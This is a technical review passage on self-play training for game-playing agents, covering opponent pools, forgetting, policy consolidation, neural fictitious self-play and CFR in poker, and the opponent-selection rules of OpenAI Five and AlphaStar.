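If the players start at distance $r$ from the equilibrium, solving these equations as a power series gives

$$u^2+v^2=r^2\Big(1+\frac{(4t)^2}{2}+\frac{(4t)^4}{96}+\dots\Big),$$

and all the remaining terms are positive too. The latest policies therefore spiral outwards until a probability reaches 0 or 1. This happens even in continuous time, where training against the current opponent would keep them on a circle. Starting from 0.1, the distance reaches 1 after about 2.1 units of time. Each player is responding to what its opponent used to do, so it turns back too late.

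If older versions of the opponent help in sumo, it is probably because they keep the contest even and make the agent practise skills, such as balance, that are useful against any opponent.

### The sumo tournament

Bansal and colleagues trained sumo agents with four values of $\delta$ and had them play each other. Because the agents' relative strength varied during training, the researchers averaged the results over 30 points in training, 100 iterations apart, after the first 3,000 iterations. Each win rate at each point came from 800 games. The table shows each agent's average results against the other three. The remaining games were draws.

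| $\delta$ | Training opponents | Humanoid wins | Humanoid losses | Ant wins | Ant losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Newest version only | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.41 |
| 0.8 | Newest fifth of the history | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | Newest half | 0.63 | 0.17 | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| 0.0 | Whole history | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.32 |

Among the humanoids, the agent with $\delta=0.5$ beat all three others, winning 73% of its matches against the whole-history agent and losing 16%. The whole-history agent did only a little better than the newest-only agent. It won 55% of their direct matches and lost 37%, but overall it lost slightly more often than the newest-only agent did.

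Among the ants, the agent trained against the whole history of opponents was clearly best, and the other three were almost equal. Bansal and colleagues conclude that training against only the newest opponent gives the worst results. This is clear for humanoids but much less so for ants, where the newest-only agent won 37% of its games against the $\delta=0.8$ agent and lost 36%.

They suggest that the best window differs because an untrained humanoid cannot stand and loses within a few steps, so beating it takes no skill, while an ant moving at random in a small ring is still a good opponent. This is plausible, but they did not test it, and weak early versions soon become a small part of the history. Suppose that only the first 500 versions, from the period when the reward for basic skills was still fading, are useless as opponents. With $\delta=0$, they make up half of all opponents at iteration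 1,000, but only 17% at iteration 3,000 and 8% at iteration 6,000. Either the humanoid fell behind early and never caught up, or much later versions were also too easy. Leaving out only the first few hundred versions would have helped to distinguish these possibilities.

The results are also hard to generalise. With 800 games, a single win rate is accurate to within about 3.5 percentage points, but only for these particular agents. The paper appears to use one training run for each value of $\delta$, and 30 data points from the same run are not independent tests. Bansal and colleagues observed that different random seeds often led to somewhat different behaviours, so a second set of runs might well change the order of the humanoids' middle two settings, or even the best setting. More generally, the best window depends on how long an old version remains a useful opponent, which varies with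 the body, the task and the speed of learning.

Even with a wider window, all the opponents come from a single training run. Bansal and colleagues found that after very long training, policies did well against the opponents they had trained against but poorly against opponents from runs with other random seeds. So they trained three policies together, with each facing current and past versions of all three. They then played the policy with the highest recent training reward in this group against the best of three policies that had trained separately. The humanoid from the group was significantly better, while the two ants were about equal. Bansal and colleagues suspect that ants from different runs behave too similarly for the extra opponents to add much. The StarCraft II program AlphaStar later trained with a much larger group, called a league.

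### Measuring forgetting

A direct test for forgetting is to play the final agent against its own checkpoints. If it has kept all its skills, it should do at least as well as its opponent in every pairing. Rho, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Guided Skill Discovery Through Self-Play for Playable Agent Control*, applied this test to simulated ants that wrestle or fence, robot arms that play air hockey and humanoid robots that box. In each of three training runs, they played the final policy, after 70,000 updates, against checkpoints going back to update 2,000, with 1,000 games per pairing. It won or drew more than half its games against every checkpoint, and in boxing it won over 80% against every earlier one. The first result is weaker evidence because it counts draws, so an agent that won 5% of its games, drew 50% and lost 45% would also pass.

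Playing all the checkpoints against each other is more informative. In *ShuttleArena*, Ding (2026) did this with 30 checkpoints of a simulated badminton player, using 200 rallies per pairing. Results did not improve steadily from earlier to later checkpoints. Some depended on the particular pairing, which Ding interprets as a sign of clashing styles and possibly of non-transitivity. If the results are non-transitive, an agent that loses to an old checkpoint has not necessarily lost a skill, since it may just have moved to another part of a cycle.

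An agent can also beat its entire history and still be easy to exploit. *FootsiesGym* (McDonald, Tsang and Kerr, 2026) compared training methods in a simple two-player fighting game. One method played 80% of its games against the current policy and the rest against stored checkpoints, favouring those that the agent lost to. Its agents had a positive average score against the agents from every other method. But when McDonald and colleagues trained new adversaries to beat each final policy, the agents trained partly against checkpoints did not do significantly better than ordinary PPO agents. The study used five training runs per method and three adversaries per run, so it could have missed a modest difference.

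### Policy consolidation

An agent could also keep a record of its past behaviour inside itself. *Policy Consolidation for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Kaplanis, Shanahan and Clopath, 2019) proposes such a method for settings where storing every past agent is impractical. The agent trains only against the newest version of itself, but contains a chain of eight policy networks. The first, $\pi_1$, chooses the actions, and the other seven record its behaviour over longer and longer periods.

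They start from the version of PPO with a KL penalty. In the chain, every network has such a penalty, and it grows by a factor $\omega$ from one network to the next. Further penalties hold each network near its neighbours. The training objective is the average of

$$\rho A-\sum_{k=1}^{8}\beta\omega^{k-1}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_k^{\text{old}})-\omega_{1,2}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_1\|\pi_2^{\text{old}})-\sum_{k=2}^{8}\Big[\omega\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k-1}^{\text{old}})+\mathrm{KL}(\pi_k\|\pi_{k+1}^{\text{old}})\Big].$$

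Here $\rho A$ is the usual policy-gradient term for $\pi_1$, "old" marks a network as it was before the update, and $\pi_9^{\text{old}}$ stands for $\pi_8$. The first sum controls how fast each network can change. With $\omega=4$, the penalty on the eighth network is $4^7$, or 16,384, times the penalty on the first. The remaining terms pass information both ways along the chain. When $\pi_1$ learns something new, the slower networks gradually follow, and meanwhile pull $\pi_1$ back towards its earlier behaviour.

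Kaplanis and colleagues tested this on ant sumo, saving checkpoints only for evaluation. The final agents with the chain beat almost all their past selves and lost only to a few very late versions, by small margins. Ordinary PPO agents trained in the same way did worse. Those with weak or self-adjusting KL penalties lost to a significant portion of their past selves, and those with clipping had volatile results. A stronger KL penalty prevented most of the forgetting, but these agents were weaker than the ones with the chain at every stage of training.

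By the end of training, the agents with the chain were better on average than all the PPO agents, though only marginally better than those with the self-adjusting penalty. They learned more slowly at first than some of the PPO agents, possibly because all eight networks begin as copies of the untrained policy, so the chain initially pulls the agent back towards it. The results come from three runs of the new method. None of the PPO agents trained against old opponents, so the experiment does not show whether the chain can replace a pool of them.

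The slower networks cannot serve as stored opponents either. In a separate experiment, a humanoid's training alternated between two movement tasks, and even the slowest networks did badly on the first task soon after training moved to the second. Kaplanis and colleagues conclude that the chain does not always store memories as complete, working policies.

### Opponent pools in 2026

Recent systems usually combine old opponents with many games against the newest one. Rho and colleagues add a checkpoint to the opponent pool every 2,000 updates. They choose the latest checkpoint with a probability between 0.6 and 0.8 and otherwise draw uniformly from the older ones. The opponent stays fixed for the whole game. In ant sumo, four people played the final agent five times each and won two of the 20 games. Rho and colleagues did not run a version without the pool, so how much the pool contributed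 is unclear.

Ding began with sampling that strongly favoured recent opponents, but progress tended to level off at about 3 million training steps. Ding then drew 70% of opponents from a broad range of past checkpoints, favouring newer ones, and only 20% from the most recent stage of training. The remaining 10% were hand-written players. *SkyNet* (Haile, 2026), a program for the card game Skyjo, uses the current policy for 70% of self-play opponents and draws the other 30% uniformly from the pool. Large early swings in its win rate ended after Haile introduced the pool, but he increased the number of self-play games at the same time.

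*Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* offers a more direct comparison. Three pursuers try to catch one evader. During training, both sides play half their games against the newest opponent and half against opponents drawn from a pool, with harder opponents more likely to be drawn. The table compares these pursuers with ones trained only against the newest evader, over 10,000 games per pairing.

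| Evader in the test | Caught by pool-trained pursuers | Caught by newest-only pursuers |
|---|---|---|
| Scripted | 88.1% | 69.3% |
| Trained against the newest pursuers only | 93.3% | 50.9% |
| Trained against a pool of pursuers | 88.4% | 22.5% |

The middle row is the most informative because its evader came from the newest-only scheme, and pursuers from the same scheme still caught it much less often. But the paper reports no repeated training runs and includes no test of a pool with uniform sampling.

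The wind-farm study, *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control*, suggests the opposite. A controller steers two turbines while an adversary falsifies its sensor readings. The study compares three training schemes. In newest-only training, each new controller faces only the latest adversary. In whole-history training, it faces opponents drawn uniformly from random noise and all earlier adversaries. In simultaneous training, the controller and adversary learn at the same time.

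The best controllers and adversaries from the three schemes then played against each other. The newest-only controller did best. Even in its worst pairing, it produced 7.9% more power than a farm with no steering, while a controller trained only on random noise produced 39% less in its worst pairing.

Newest-only training caused forgetting during training. The controller from round 6 could no longer cope with random noise, and the one from round 9 did badly even with accurate readings. The whole-history controllers did best in both conditions in nearly every round, but after round 8 they too forgot how to handle accurate readings. The paper does not list accurate readings among the pool's contents, which may explain why the controllers lost that skill.

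This is weak evidence against pools. The researchers chose the winning controller from many rounds, tested it in only five wind conditions, and warned that other random seeds would almost certainly give different results.

### What a pool costs

Running many checkpoints at once can be a bigger problem than finding space to store them. Rho and colleagues simulate 4,096 games in parallel, and a separate opponent for each would need too much GPU memory. They therefore divide the games into 10 groups that each share one opponent, so the learner faces at most 10 different opponents at a time. They redraw the opponents every 200 updates.

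The other drawback is that the agent plays some games against opponents too weak to learn from. Suppose that a version stops being useful once it is 1,000 iterations old. At iteration 5,000, sampling from the whole history wastes 80% of the games, and $\delta=0.5$ wastes 60%. Setting $\delta=0.8$ wastes none, but the agent then gets no practice against versions more than 1,000 iterations old.

Zhong, Zhou and Peng (2020), in *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization*, saw this drawback in a small grid-based soccer game. Agents that trained against random past opponents learned more slowly than those that trained against the latest or the best past agent. The researchers attribute this to the many games against weak opponents. *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning under Imperfect Information in Big 2* gives the same explanation for why its agents did better when they trained against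 their current selves: training against past versions was partly spent on punishing "stale mistakes". The gap was 3.7 to 6.1 percentage points for a value-based learner and smaller for PPO. The same concern applies to training agents for the strategy game Generals.io.

Two ways to reduce the waste are to choose difficult opponents more often, as the drone study does, and to play mostly against the newest version. If Rho and colleagues' scheme uses the latest checkpoint 70% of the time, the same assumption implies that only about 24% of games are wasted at iteration 5,000. But with 35 checkpoints in the pool, each of the 34 older ones then appears in fewer than 1% of games.

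## Poker: learning an average of past strategies

Bansal and colleagues kept the latest policy of each wrestler. A year earlier, *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Self-Play in Imperfect-Information Games* (Heinrich and Silver, 2016) had introduced neural fictitious self-play (NFSP), which keeps an average of past strategies instead. NFSP trains one network to beat the opponent's past play and a second to imitate the first network's average behavior over training. It was the first deep reinforcement learning method known to approach a Nash equilibrium through self-play, which it did in a small version of poker.

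### Why deep Q-learning struggles

A deep Q-network, or DQN, is a neural network that produces the estimates $Q(s,a)$ used in Q-learning. In poker, the situation $s$ is everything the player can see: its own cards, the public cards and the betting so far. Apart from occasional random moves, a DQN agent takes the action with the highest estimate, so its play is nearly deterministic.

Predictable players lose at poker. If a player bets only with strong cards, the opponent can fold to every bet. If the player also bets with every weak hand, the opponent can profitably call. A good player bluffs with some weak hands, some of the time. At equilibrium, when a player sometimes bluffs and sometimes gives up with the same hand, both actions have the same expected value, so even perfect value estimates would not show how often to choose each.

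The replay buffer also goes out of date abruptly when both players are DQNs, because a tiny change in the opponent's value estimates can switch it from always bluffing with a certain hand to never bluffing with it. According to *Stabilising Experience Replay for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, earlier multi-agent work shortened the buffer or dropped it, which meant learning less from each game. But old records are not harmful in themselves, since fictitious play requires a best response to all the opponent's past play. Heinrich and Silver kept the buffer and made the opponent's play change more slowly.

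### The algorithm

Each player has its own agent, with two networks and two memories. Training repeats these steps:

1. Before each game, the agent chooses which network will play it. With probability $\eta$, which is 0.1 in the main experiments, it uses the best-response network $Q$. Otherwise it uses the average-policy network $\Pi$.
2. The agent stores every move and its result in a buffer of recent experience.
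3. If $Q$ played the game, the agent also stores each situation and chosen action in a second memory, which samples its entire history.
4. It trains $Q$ on the first memory by reducing the squared difference between $Q(s,a)$ and $r+\max_{a'}Q'(s',a')$, where $Q'$ is a slightly older copy of the network.
5. It trains $\Pi$ on the second memory by reducing $-\log\Pi(a|s)$, which makes $\Pi$ more likely to choose the actions that $Q$ chose.

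The final product is $\Pi$.

If the agents always played $\Pi$, they would face each other's average policies, as in fictitious play, but would generate no best-response games for $\Pi$ to imitate. The mixing parameter $\eta$ solves this. It also gives each agent a short forecast of its opponent. Writing $\beta$ for the opponent's best-response policy, the agent faces

$$(1-\eta)\Pi+\eta\beta=\Pi+\eta(\beta-\Pi),$$

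which is the average policy moved slightly in the direction in which it is already heading. Optimistic updates in matching pennies use a similar kind of anticipation.

The mixture also limits how suddenly the learner's problem can change. Even if $\beta$ reverses completely, only a tenth of the opponent's games change, so no policy's expected payoff can move by more than a tenth of the game's payoff range. The average also changes more slowly over time. *Fictitious Self-Play in Extensive-Form Games* (Heinrich, Lanctot and Silver, 2015), the forerunner of NFSP, proves that when a new policy enters the opponent's average with weight $\alpha$, a best response to the old average falls short of the new optimum by at most $\alpha$ times the payoff range. In fictitious play, $\alpha$ is about 0.001 at the thousandth step.

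### Giving every moment equal weight

The second memory has room for only part of the agent's history, so the agent chooses what to keep by reservoir sampling. The first $k$ records fill the memory. After that, the agent stores record $n$ with probability $k/n$, in place of a randomly chosen old one. Any record already in the memory survives this step with probability $1-\frac{k}{n}\cdot\frac{1}{k}=\frac{n-1}{n}$. The probability that a later record $i$ is still there after $n$ records is therefore

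$$\frac{k}{i}\cdot\frac{i}{i+1}\cdot\frac{i+1}{i+2}\cdots\frac{n-1}{n}=\frac{k}{n},$$

which does not depend on $i$. The same holds for the first $k$ records. With room for 2 million records out of 20 million, a move from the start of training and a move from the end each have a 10% chance of being in the memory. A buffer that kept only the latest 2 million would cover the last tenth of training, and $\Pi$ would imitate one stretch of the cycle instead of averaging over all of it.

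### Averaging over whole games

In a game with several moves, the average must also account for how often each policy reaches a situation. Suppose an agent has used two policies equally often with the same weak hand. Policy A usually calls in the first round and then always bluffs in the second. Policy B seldom calls, and when it does, it gives up in the second round.

| Policy | Calls in round 1 | Bluffs in round 2 after calling | Bluffs as a share of all games |
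|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| B | 10% | 0% | 0% |
| A or B, by a coin toss before each game | 50% | 90% | 45% |
| Each probability averaged separately | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The coin toss is the correct average. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, describe fictitious play's average in the same way: draw one past policy at the start of each game and follow it to the end. The agent then reaches the second round in 50% of games, 45% with A and 5% with B, so it bluffs in nine out of ten of them. In general,

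$$\bar\pi(a|s)=\frac{\sum_k w_k\,x_k(s)\,\pi_k(a|s)}{\sum_k w_k\,x_k(s)},$$

where $w_k$ is the weight of policy $k$ and $x_k(s)$ is the probability that the player's own choices under that policy lead to $s$. Heinrich and colleagues compared the two kinds of averaging in Leduc hold'em, a small poker game, over five runs of 400,000 iterations each. Separate averaging gave noisy results, while the correct version came much closer to equilibrium every time.

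NFSP gets these weights without calculating them. If the agent plays 100 games with each policy, and the opponent never ends a hand early, the memory receives 90 second-round records from A and 10 from B. A network that imitates these records learns to bluff 90% of the time. But the opponent affects which hands reach the second round. If it had ended half of A's hands in the first round but none of B's, the memory would have received 45 records from A and 10 from B, and the network would learn to bluff 82% of the time. Heinrich and colleagues expect this bias to fade as the opponent's average policy settles.

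### Results in Leduc hold'em

Leduc hold'em uses a deck of six cards, two of each rank. Each player receives one card, and a round of betting follows. One public card is then dealt before a second round of betting. *Single Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2019) gives the usual limits as bets of 2 chips in the first round and 4 in the second, with at most two bets or raises per round. The game is small enough for a computer to calculate exploitability exactly.

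Heinrich and Silver first tuned NFSP with a single hidden layer of 64 units, a recent-experience buffer of 200,000 moves and a reservoir of 2 million. When they then changed only the network size, larger networks did better. NFSP reached an exploitability of 0.06, about the same as exact fictitious play after 1,000 iterations.

Heinrich and Silver tested 12 combinations of learning rate, exploration and memory type for the DQN baseline and used the best. They also trained a second network to record DQN's average behaviour without affecting its play. DQN's latest policy was highly exploitable, as expected of a deterministic player, but its average did not approach equilibrium either, so averaging a learner's history without changing how it played was not enough. Heinrich and Silver argue that DQN's near-deterministic games were too similar and covered too few situations, whereas NFSP agents,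 which mostly play their average policies, generate more varied data that changes smoothly.

Changes to NFSP itself also made it worse. Progress stalled with $\eta=0.5$, and training diverged when a sliding window of recent moves replaced the reservoir. A reservoir that favoured newer records gave noisy results.

Other researchers have reproduced the Leduc result, although performance depends on the settings. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel*, Walton and Lisy (2021) closely matched a stronger published baseline using four layers of 128 units instead of the default settings of OpenSpiel, a public library of games and algorithms. In *Deep Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, Brown, Lerer and colleagues (2018) reached 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, which they describe as substantially better than the original result.

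### Results in limit hold'em

Limit Texas hold'em is a full-sized poker game with a 52-card deck, four betting rounds and fixed bet sizes. Players measure their results per hand in thousandths of a big blind, a forced bet made at the start of the hand. Someone who always folds loses 750, and experts typically win 40 to 60 in high-stakes online games.

Heinrich and Silver tried nine configurations and chose networks with four hidden layers of 512 or 1,024 units. They played the resulting agent against the top three limit hold'em programs from the 2014 Annual Computer Poker Competition.

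| Opponent | NFSP's result, in thousandths of a big blind per hand |
|---|---|
| escabeche | −52.1 ± 8.5 |
| SmooCT | −17.4 ± 9.0 |
| Hyperborean | −13.6 ± 9.2 |

NFSP lost to all three, but Heinrich and Silver call it competitive with superhuman programs because its results resemble those of the competition's top half. That is impressive for a method that started with only the rules of poker. The version in the table always chose the average policy's most likely action. During training, that version lost about 20 to SmooCT, while the average policy lost about 50. The average policy probably still contained occasional mistakes from earlier in training, which the deterministic version left out. But the convergence theory covers only the average policy, and an opponent that adapted could exploit a deterministic player. Heinrich and Silver report win rates for this game but not exploitability,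 so the results do not show how close NFSP came to equilibrium.

### What the convergence theorem covers

Robinson's theorem requires exact best responses and exact averages. Heinrich and colleagues rely on a more tolerant version, published by Leslie and Collins in 2006. It still guarantees convergence in two-player zero-sum games, provided that:

- the weight of each new policy shrinks towards zero, but slowly enough that the weights add up to infinity;
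- the best responses become exact in the limit;
- errors in the average die away.

In Leduc, the reservoir meets the condition on the weights. Neural networks don't guarantee the other two conditions, because deep Q-learning may never find a near-best response and the second network may never copy the average accurately. In limit hold'em, the weights eventually violate their condition too, because the agent stores every new record with a probability of at least 0.25 in a memory that holds 30 million. After 120 million records, older ones therefore start to lose weight, and newer ones replace about half of them with every further 83 million. Heinrich and colleagues left open whether a fixed amount of training per step could guarantee convergence, even without deep networks.

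Heinrich and Silver added two of these errors to exact fictitious play. Exploitability levelled off when each new policy had a constant weight. When they added random moves to the best-response calculation, exploitability kept falling, though more randomness gave worse results. This suggests that moderate errors limit accuracy without making training collapse.

Equal weighting also makes the average slow to correct mistakes. Suppose the best-response network drops a bad bluff after 10 million records. When the total reaches 20 million, half of the relevant records still contain the bluff. Only a tenth of games add records to the second memory, so collecting the extra 10 million takes roughly 100 million moves. Wang and Abernethy and colleagues both give counterexamples showing that even exact fictitious play can be very slow.

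For two players, NFSP needs four networks and four memories, and the two best-response networks serve only to train the others. Zhang and colleagues note that later methods often draw opponents at random from stored past policies instead, which removes the need for an averaging network during training. Rudolph and colleagues found that NFSP does not outperform well-tuned policy-gradient methods such as PPO. It is still used, though. *Energy as a Concealable State in Adversarial UAV Patrolling* (2026) used it for a game between a patrolling drone and an attacker after independent deep Q-learners had cycled.

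### Minimising regret instead

The strongest poker programs of the period used counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR). Brown and colleagues credit it with all the recent milestones in poker, including the near-complete solution of limit hold'em in 2015. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) write that Libratus and DeepStack, two expert-level programs for no-limit hold'em, were built on regret minimisation.

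For every action in every situation, CFR keeps a running total of how much more the player would have earned there by always choosing that action. It weights each amount by the probability that the cards and the opponent's choices allow the situation to arise. In the next round of training, the player chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the totals for raising, calling and folding are 3, 1 and −2, the player raises 75% of the time and calls 25%.

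These totals bound the player's regret over the whole game. That regret grows no faster than $\sqrt T$, so the average policy approaches equilibrium at a rate of at least $1/\sqrt T$. The regret bound holds for any sequence of opponent policies, so CFR does not need the opponent to change slowly, although it too must output an average.

The usual form of CFR has to work through the game tree and keep a table of situations. Limit hold'em has more than $10^{14}$ situations, so programmers grouped similar hands, which took considerable expertise. Brown and colleagues developed Deep CFR, which replaces the table with neural networks. In a shortened form of hold'em, Deep CFR reached an exploitability of 37 thousandths of a big blind per game, compared with 47 for NFSP. In limit hold'em, it beat NFSP by 43 thousandths of a big blind per game.

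Changing targets still caused problems for the neural networks used with CFR. Brown and colleagues retrained the regret network from scratch at every iteration, because continuing to train the same one made the final exploitability about 50% higher. They suspect that a single network gets stuck as its objective changes. The choice of memory also mattered, as it had in NFSP. With a sliding window instead of a reservoir, exploitability began to rise once the memory was full. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Deep (Predictive) Discounted Counterfactual Regret Minimization*, adapted faster variants of CFR to neural networks and report quicker convergence than other neural methods that learn from sampled play.

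## StarCraft II and Dota 2: choosing opponents from a large pool

Neural fictitious self-play and counterfactual regret minimisation both end with an average of many past policies. OpenAI Five and DeepMind's AlphaStar, both from 2019, ended with only the latest policy, as Bansal and colleagues had with their wrestlers. Both programs played video games far larger than poker. OpenAI Five beat the world champions at Dota 2, and AlphaStar reached the highest league of StarCraft II. Researchers still use the two programs' rules for choosing opponents from a pool of past policies. For example, McDonald and colleagues used AlphaStar's rule in their fighting-game tests.

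### OpenAI Five

In Dota 2, two teams of five heroes fight to destroy each other's base, and each team sees only the area around its own units. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2019) controlled all five heroes on a team with copies of one network and subtracted the opposing team's reward from each team's own. Each team therefore counts as one player in a zero-sum game. They trained the network with PPO over ten months.

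The current policy played itself in 80% of games and past versions in the other 20%. Playing past versions was meant to prevent forgetting, which Berner and colleagues call "strategy collapse".

A quality score $q_i$ decides how often past version $i$ appears. The trainer picks it with probability

$$\sigma_i=\frac{e^{q_i}}{\sum_j e^{q_j}}.$$

Every 10 iterations, the current policy joins the pool with a score equal to the highest one there. If the agent loses to version $i$, the score stays the same. If the agent wins, the score falls:

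$$q_i\leftarrow q_i-\frac{\eta}{N\sigma_i},$$

where $N$ is the size of the pool and $\eta$ is 0.01. Dividing by $\sigma_i$ corrects for the fact that some versions play more often than others. If the agent beats version $i$ with probability $p_i$, the average fall per game against the pool is $\sigma_i p_i\times\eta/(N\sigma_i)=\eta p_i/N$, so it depends only on how easy the version is to beat. Take a pool of 100 versions and 100,000 games against it. A version that always loses drops by 10 points, one that loses half the time drops by 5, and the trainer then picks the second about 150 times as often as the first.

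Scores never rise, though, so the rule is slow to bring back an opponent that the agent has forgotten how to beat. Suppose that opponent's score is 5 points below the top score, and the agent wins half its games against the top-scoring opponents. The top score falls by 0.005 every $N$ games, so it takes $1{,}000N$ games to reach the forgotten opponent's score.

Early in training, when the agent was improving quickly, the trainer soon stopped using old versions. Later, it used many more of them. Berner and colleagues describe the 80/20 split without comparing it with other splits, so how much the old versions helped is unknown. They say they chose many details, even large ones, for historical reasons or after preliminary tests.

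Stale data remained a problem at this scale even though PPO discards old games. Early in the project, the system sent each game for training only after it ended, when the policy that had played the opening could be an hour out of date. Berner and colleagues switched to sending about 30 seconds of play at a time. When they added artificial delays to measure the effect of stale data, training slowed severely once the data came from a policy more than a few versions old.

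In April 2019, OpenAI Five beat the Dota 2 champions, Team OG, 2–0, with 17 of the game's 117 heroes available. It then played the public for four days, winning 99.4% of 7,257 games and losing 42 to 29 different teams. Excluding the 3,140 games that opponents abandoned, it won 99.0%. The public could look for weaknesses, but four days of human attempts are a much weaker test than training a new agent to beat the fixed policy.

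### The AlphaStar league

A StarCraft II player gathers resources, builds an army and commands it in real time, seeing only what its own units can see. Different armies counter each other, so strategies easily form cycles. In *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*, Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues (2019) put the number of possible actions at about $10^{26}$ per step. They first trained a network to imitate moves from 971,000 human games, then improved it by reinforcement learning. In the second stage, a KL penalty kept the policy close to the imitation policy, and some games gave an extra reward for following a strategy taken from human play.

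The league consisted of a pool of saved players and twelve agents that were still learning. Each of the game's three races (Terran, Protoss and Zerg) had one main agent, one main exploiter and two league exploiters.

| Learner | Opponents | Saved to the pool | Reset to the imitation policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main agent | 35% current main agents, 50% all past players, 15% past main agents it can no longer beat and past main exploiters | Every 2 billion steps | Never |
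| Main exploiter | Past versions of the main agents half of the time and when its chance of winning is below 20%, otherwise the current main agents | On beating all three main agents in over 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps | Every time it is saved |
| League exploiter | All past players | On beating every player in the pool in over 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps | With probability 25% when it is saved |

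If a main agent has no forgotten opponents or strong exploiters to practise against, the 15% goes to games against current main agents.

The purpose of training is to produce strong main agents, and the exploiters help by finding their weaknesses. A main exploiter is an approximate best response to the current main agents. Training one therefore involves the same search as measuring exploitability, but it happens while the main agents can still learn to fix the weaknesses it finds. A saved copy of the exploiter stays in the pool, so the main agents keep playing against it. The next exploiter starts again from the imitation policy and may find a different weakness. League exploiters look for strategies that no agent in the pool can beat. An exploiter can itself be easy to beat, since it only has to win against its targets.

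### Prioritised fictitious self-play

AlphaStar's remedy for the games that uniform sampling wastes on weak opponents is prioritised fictitious self-play, which weights each stored opponent by a function of the learner's current win rate $p_i$ against it:

$$\sigma_i=\frac{f(p_i)}{\sum_j f(p_j)},\qquad f_{\text{hard}}(p)=(1-p)^k.$$

This formula follows from a choice of objective. Suppose the learner wants to reduce the combined size of its loss rates, measured as

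$$L=\Big(\sum_i(1-p_i)^{k+1}\Big)^{1/(k+1)}.$$

Differentiating gives the direction in which $L$ falls fastest:

$$-\nabla L=L^{-k}\sum_i(1-p_i)^k\,\nabla p_i.$$

Games against opponent $i$ are used to estimate $\nabla p_i$, the change to the policy that would raise the win rate against that opponent. A learner that meets opponents in proportion to $(1-p_i)^k$ therefore moves in the direction that reduces $L$ fastest, and the remaining factor in the gradient affects only the step size. With $k=0$, sampling is uniform and the learner maximises its average win rate. As $k$ grows, $L$ approaches the largest loss rate, so the learner concentrates on the opponent it loses to most often. This is why Vinyals and colleagues describe $f_{\text{hard}}$ as a smooth approximation to maximising the worst-case result.

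A second function, $f_{\text{var}}(p)=p(1-p)$, guides the choice of opponents for the main exploiters and for main agents that are struggling. It favours opponents about as strong as the learner, because $p(1-p)$, the variance of a win-or-loss result, is largest when $p$ is one half.

The table shows how often a learner meets three checkpoints under each rule.

| | Checkpoint A | Checkpoint B | Checkpoint C |
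|---|---|---|---|
| Learner's win rate | 95% | 70% | 40% |
| Uniform sampling | 33% | 33% | 33% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $k=1$ | 5% | 32% | 63% |
| $f_{\text{hard}}$ with $k=2$ | 1% | 20% | 80% |
| $f_{\text{var}}$ | 10% | 42% | 48% |

The difference matters more in a large pool. Suppose the learner beats each of 99 players 95% of the time but beats one exploiter only 10% of the time. The exploiter gets 1% of the games under uniform sampling, 15% with $k=1$, and 77% with $k=2$.

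Prioritised sampling can also stop the cycling in matching pennies. Put two opponents in the pool, one that always shows heads and one that always shows tails. The first player shows heads with probability $p$, so it wins a share $p$ of its games against the first opponent and $1-p$ against the second. With $k=1$, the trainer picks the heads player with probability $1-p$, so the average opponent's leaning is $v=2(1-p)-1=-u$. The learning equation $du/dt=4v$ becomes

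$$\frac{du}{dt}=-4u,$$

and the player's leaning shrinks steadily to zero. Under uniform sampling, the two opponents cancel out and the player never changes, even if it always shows heads.

This works if the win rates are recent and the pool contains the right opponents. If the win rates are more than $\pi/8$ units of time out of date (a quarter of the time ordinary self-play takes to go round the circle), the player overshoots and its swings keep growing. AlphaStar used separate machines to keep re-estimating the results between players. If the pool contained only the heads player, the learner would settle on always showing heads and lose every game to an opponent that always shows tails. In StarCraft II, nobody can list all the strategies in advance, so the exploiters have to find them.

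### Testing the parts of the league

Vinyals and colleagues tested the components of their method in a smaller setting, with one map, one race and 10 billion training steps. At the reported speed of 50,000 steps per second, that is about a nineteenth of the full 44-day run. The first comparison used only main agents and varied their opponents. The last column gives the agent's win rate against the past version of itself that was hardest to beat, averaged over training.

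| Opponents | Elo rating | Lowest win rate against own past |
|---|---|---|
| Past versions, uniform | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, prioritised | 1,273 | 70% |
| Current self | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half current self, half prioritised past | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong agent that typically lost to at least one of its own past versions. Agents trained only against past versions could still beat them but improved slowly. Training on a mixture of the two produced agents that improved quickly and could still beat their past versions. Ratings did not reveal the self-play agent's weakness, because it was rated only 21 points below the mixed agent, a gap that means the mixed agent would win about 51% of games between them.

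A second comparison added the exploiters and included relative population performance, which Vinyals and colleagues use to measure how exploitable a league is. The measure is the result when two leagues play each other, each using its best mixture of players.

| League | Elo rating of the main agents | Relative population performance |
|---|---|---|
| Main agents only | 1,540 | 6% |
| With main exploiters | 1,693 | 35% |
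| With main and league exploiters | 1,824 | 62% |

The total gain of 284 points corresponds to winning about two games in three. However, the opponents used for the ratings included 20 league exploiters from the full training run, which may have favoured agents that had trained with exploiters. Each exploiter is also an additional learner, so if it received as much training as a main agent, as it did in the full league, the larger leagues used much more computation.

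Human data made an even bigger difference. Without any, the agent's rating was 149. Starting from the imitation policy raised it to 1,020, and adding the KL penalty towards that policy raised it to 1,400. This last gain of 380 points was more than both kinds of exploiter added together. Vinyals and colleagues credit human data mainly with maintaining a wide range of strategies, since random exploration would almost never discover, for example, how to build and use an air force. But the penalty also limits how far each player's policy can move, and so how much the environment its opponents face can change.

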